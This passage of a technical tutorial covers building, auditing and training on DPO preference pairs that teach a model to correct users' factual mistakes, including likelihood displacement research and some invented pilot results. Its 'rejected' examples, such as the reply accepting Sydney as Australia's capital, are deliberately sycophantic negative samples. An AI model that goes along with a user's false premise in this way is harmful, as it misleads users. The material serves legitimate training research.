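| Rejected | "The user's message contains a factual mistake. Reply in two or three friendly sentences that answer the question and accept the mistake as true." |

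Both instructions specify the same tone and length, so these are less likely to reveal which response is labeled as rejected. The developer removes the instructions before training, so the student trains only on the user's question and the two responses.

| | Good pair | Useless pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How far is Australia's capital, Sydney, from Melbourne? | Why did Einstein fail math at school? |
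| Chosen | Happy to help! The capital is actually Canberra, though many people think it's Sydney. It's about 660 km from Melbourne by road. | That's a popular story, but Einstein was good at math. He had learned calculus by about 15. |
| Rejected | Happy to help! Australia's capital is about 880 km from Melbourne by road. The drive takes around nine hours. | He didn't, although many people think so. Einstein did well in math at school. |

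The Sydney pair contrasts a correction with an answer that accepts the mistake. In the Einstein pair, the model ignored the second instruction and corrected the mistake in both responses, so that pair's label is arbitrary, and DPO would train the student to avoid a good correction.

### Auditing 200 pairs

The developer generates 2,000 pairs and draws 200 at random for a person to read. The reader sees the two responses in each pair in random order, without labels, and records whether each response corrects the mistake, is polite and gets its other facts right. A pair passes if the chosen response politely corrects the mistake and the rejected one goes along with it just as politely.

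In this sample, 160 pairs pass, so the estimate for the full set is 80%. The usual 95% interval for a proportion $p$ from $n$ pairs is

$$
p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.80 \pm 0.055 .
$$

This gives a range of about 74 to 86%, or roughly 1,490 to 1,710 good pairs out of 2,000. An audit of 50 pairs would have had a margin of 11 points. Reading 800 pairs would take four times as long as reading 200 but would only halve the margin.

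The other 40 pairs fail in different ways.

| Fault | Pairs in the sample | Estimate for the full set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both responses correct the mistake | 22 | 220 |
| Both responses go along with it | 9 | 90 |
| The rejected response announces that it is accepting a mistake | 6 | 60 |
| Only the rejected response corrects the mistake | 3 | 30 |

The last row gives the number of inverted pairs directly, so the developer doesn't have to infer it from an average quality gap. But three examples are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval is about 0.5 to 4.3%, or 10 to 86 pairs in the full set. Even if the reader had found none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

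### Filter, rewrite or change the source

Suppose a person takes a minute to read a pair and earns $30 an hour, so each reading costs $0.50. Generating a pair costs $0.002, and having an AI judge check it costs $0.005. The audit has already cost $100.

| Option | Further cost | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every pair | $0 | 2,000 pairs, about 80% good |
| Have a person read the other 1,800 | $900 | About 1,600 pairs, nearly all good |
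| Filter with an AI judge | $10 | About 1,600 pairs, about 95% good |
| Rewrite the prompts, regenerate and audit again | $104 | 2,000 pairs, share of good ones unknown |
| Use the student's own failures and audit again | $134 | 2,000 pairs with realistic mistakes, share of good ones unknown |

The developer can also use the audited pairs to test the judge. Suppose it keeps 152 of the 160 good pairs and 8 of the 40 bad ones. At those rates, it would keep 1,520 good pairs and 80 bad ones from the full set, so 95% of the remaining pairs would be good. Because the error rate on bad pairs comes from only 40 examples, a range of about 92 to 97% is more realistic. The judge's task is fairly easy, since the developer can give it the correct fact and ask whether each response states it.

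The developer chooses the filter because human reading accounts for most of the cost of the alternatives, and the judge can easily spot the most common fault, a pair with two corrections. If most of the failures were announcements instead, rewriting one sentence of the prompt might fix them. The student's own failures would be a better source of rejected responses if the model had corrected the mistake in most of the ones it wrote.

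Filtering can also change the mix of questions. If the model repeats obscure errors but not famous myths, for example, the filter would remove most of the questions about famous myths. The developer compares the topics before and after filtering, then writes more questions where too few remain.

### A small pilot

Before using the whole dataset, the developer trains copies of the student on 1,000 filtered pairs. The test has 300 new questions that contain a mistake and 300 that don't. Without the second set, a student that corrected every user would get a perfect score.

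The comparison runs follow Geng and colleagues, who trained on the chosen responses alone and on pairs with reversed labels. The developer tunes the learning rate separately for SFT and DPO, since a poor setting for either would make the comparison unfair. These are the invented results:

| Training | Corrects a mistake | "Corrects" a true statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 3% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 74% | 6% |
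| DPO on the pairs | 84% | 5% |
| DPO with reversed labels | 41% | 2% |

With 300 questions, a difference of less than about 7 points between two runs could easily be chance. DPO's 10-point lead over SFT is therefore reasonable evidence that the rejected responses help, and the drop with reversed labels shows that the direction of the preference matters.

| Result | What it would mean |
| --- | --- |
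| SFT does as well as DPO | The good answers are enough, and the developer can drop the rejected ones |
| SFT hurts but DPO helps | The chosen answers are poor models to imitate, but the contrast is still useful |
| DPO helps with either labeling | The student is learning something common to both responses, such as their format |
| No run changes anything | There are too few pairs, too little contrast or too low a learning rate |
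| DPO hurts although its loss falls | The student is learning a shortcut, or probability is moving to bad answers |

One more run could move the rejected responses to the wrong questions, to test whether they need to fit the question at all.

The developer should also sample several answers to each question, to help show whether DPO made the student more consistent at something it could already do or enabled it to do something new. *Olmo 3* reports evidence of new ability. With up to 32 attempts per problem, its reasoning model solved more competition math problems after DPO than before.

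The pilot also needs some unrelated tests. In the 32B version of Olmo's direct-answer model, DPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 8.2 to 23.3 but lowered the safety average from 92.1 to 88.9, a loss that a pilot testing only math would have missed.

### Reading the training log

DPO software prints a few numbers during training. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, defines the main ones.

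| Log entry | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `logps/chosen` | Average log-likelihood of the chosen responses |
| `rewards/chosen` | $\beta$ times the change in that log-likelihood relative to the reference policy |
| `rewards/rejected` | The same quantity for the rejected responses |
| `rewards/margins` | The chosen reward minus the rejected reward |
| `rewards/accuracies` | Share of pairs in which the chosen reward is higher |

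At the first step the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. In a healthy run, both move away from these values gradually. In a sample log from Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, the loss is still 0.684 after 8% of training, and the margin is only 0.002. The two rewards in that log differ by 0.021, about ten times the printed margin, so the rewards and the margin seem to be on different scales. Developers should calculate the margin from the rewards before comparing results from different tools.

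**Pair accuracy near 100% within a few steps is a warning sign.** With batches of 20, the student has seen only 100 pairs after five steps. If it already ranks 99% of pairs correctly, it is probably relying on something simpler than checking facts, such as the word "actually". A classifier that sees only surface features can help find the cause. High accuracy later in training is normal for constructed pairs.

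Held-out pairs from the same source won't expose a shortcut, because they contain it too. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4B model on 549 pairs about company filings. Most of the rejected responses were good answers that GPT-4o-mini had shortened, removing their numbers, dates and section references. The average margin was 7.12 on the training pairs and 6.98 on pairs the model had never seen. The close match shows that the model hadn't simply memorized its training data, but it doesn't show which difference between chosen and rejected responses the model had learned. Handwritten pairs, with a blunt correction as the chosen response and a charming falsehood as the rejected one, would be a better test for the developer's student.

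**Growing length.** The log entries above describe only the fixed training pairs, so the developer has to sample new answers at each checkpoint and measure their length. Some growth is reasonable, because correcting a mistake takes an extra sentence, but it is a problem if answers to questions without mistakes also get longer.

Length can also distort the evaluation. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, compared several training methods on AlpacaEval 2. On Gemma 2 9B, AlphaDPO's raw win rate was 5 points lower than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was 8 points higher. AlphaDPO's answers were shorter, averaging 1,682 characters compared with 1,900 for DPO.

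**Falling likelihood of the chosen responses** is the hardest symptom to interpret. The loss can keep improving while both the chosen and rejected responses become less likely, as happened when Cai and colleagues took rejected responses from a 3B model. If the chosen responses lose probability, the developer needs to know which answers gain it.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, published at ICLR 2025. It is benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse answers.

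They first trained models on a single prompt whose chosen and rejected responses were one token each. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
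| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "Sure" in other spellings, "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | "No" with a space before it, "Yes" |

The first case is harmless despite the huge drop, because the model's answer is still yes. In the other two, training the model to prefer one word over another of similar meaning made words of the opposite meaning more likely.

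A model represents each token with a vector $W$, and the token's logit is the inner product of $W$ with the hidden state, the vector that summarizes the text so far. For a one-token pair, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$. Whatever the two vectors have in common cancels, and the logit rises for any third token whose vector points in the remaining direction.

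An invented example with two-number vectors shows how this can go wrong. The first number measures how negative a word is, and the second how casual it is. Let "No" be $(1, 1)$, "Never" $(1.2, 0)$ and "Yes" $(-1, 1)$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-0.2, 1)$, so the negative meaning has mostly canceled. One step of size 1 along that direction has these effects:

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
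| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | +0.8 | 85% | 80% |
| Never | −0.24 | 1% | 0.3% |
| Yes | +1.2 | 14% | 20% |

The preference for "No" over "Never" has improved, as DPO intended, but "Yes" gained the most.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model identified the refusals, which were preferred to answers that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

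| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had made them comply more often.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses, then

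$$
\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2 .
$$

In tests on groups of 512 pairs, groups with higher scores showed more displacement, meaning a larger drop in the probability of the chosen responses. In the lowest-scoring groups, that probability rose. Edit distance, which counts changes in wording, didn't predict displacement. That is reassuring for the developer's matched prompts, which produce two responses that are similar in wording but opposite on the point that matters.

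When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, and training on either type alone reduced refusals.

In the developer's original data, an estimated 220 pairs (11%) contain two corrections. They correspond to the pairs with two refusals in the refusal experiment, though they are far less common. Their labels are arbitrary, which is already a reason to remove them, and they could also push the student toward accepting mistakes.

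### Limiting the damage

In Razin and colleagues' tests, combining the DPO loss with an SFT term for the chosen responses also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

In Yuan's experiment with an SFT term, the chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, but accuracy on one of three tasks still collapsed. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. The table gives averages over eight runs.

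| Task | Before DPO | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extract a company's ticker, the filing section and the date | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Write a structured tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% |

The preference data had no examples of the sorting task, and the model began to invent categories. Accuracy fell to 85.2% after only 20 of the 180 steps and to 58.7% when the margin was about 3, then recovered slightly. A developer who looked only at the likelihood of the chosen responses would have seen nothing wrong. Yuan didn't run a version without the SFT term, so it is unclear which part of the loss caused the drop.

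In the same experiment, an exact-match scorer made extraction accuracy appear to fall to 61.6% partway through training. Nearly all the "errors" were answers such as "1" instead of "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8% when the scorer accepted both. Counting corrections by searching for the word "actually" could mislead a developer in the same way.

Stopping training early is the simplest precaution against chosen responses losing probability. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama 3 8B to summarize Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three epochs.

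| Win rate against the original model | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| SquaredPO | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO, their modified loss, divides $\beta$ by the ratio of a response's current probability to its original one, so $\beta$ doubles if the probability halves. The larger $\beta$ strengthens the pull back toward the reference policy. Training with SquaredPO prevented the decline, but the resulting summaries were hardly better than the original model's. For this dataset, one epoch of ordinary DPO was at least as good.

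Another approach is to penalize only part of the rejected response. In the Sydney pair, most of the rejected answer is harmless, including its friendly opening and sentence structure. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of chosen responses. If making a token less likely would also make the chosen responses less likely, that token gets a smaller penalty.

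They tested this on about 209,000 pairs from Dolci Instruct DPO, the dataset that combines size-based and judged labels. GAW-PO averaged 42.0 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.0 for DPO. Two benchmarks accounted for about 0.7 points of that gain, while the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 3.5 points. GAW-PO helped much more at small values of $\beta$. At 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.8. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a full training run, so the method makes little sense for a small pilot.

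*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) instead treats low-margin pairs differently from the rest. It also notes that displacement is especially risky in math and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct, so lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones. Factual corrections have the same problem, since a question about a country's capital has one right answer and many wrong ones.

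For this case, the developer removes the pairs with two corrections, trains for one epoch and tests several checkpoints. They add an SFT term only if the chosen responses become less likely and the student corrects fewer mistakes.

### Symptoms and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair accuracy near 100% within a few steps | A stock phrase, length or format reveals the label | Run the surface-feature classifier and test on handwritten pairs |
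| Pair accuracy stays near 50% | Arbitrary labels or too low a learning rate | Audit the pairs again, then try a higher rate |
| Chosen likelihood falls but the student corrects more mistakes | Probably benign displacement | Stop after one epoch and keep testing |
| Chosen likelihood falls and the student corrects fewer mistakes | Probability is moving to bad answers | Remove pairs with two similar responses, then try an SFT term |
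| All answers get longer | The chosen responses are usually longer | Balance the lengths and use length-controlled scores |
| The student "corrects" true statements | Every training question contained a mistake | Add pairs in which the user is right and the rejected response objects |
| An unrelated skill gets worse | Training has affected behavior the pairs don't cover | Use an earlier checkpoint or add examples of that skill |
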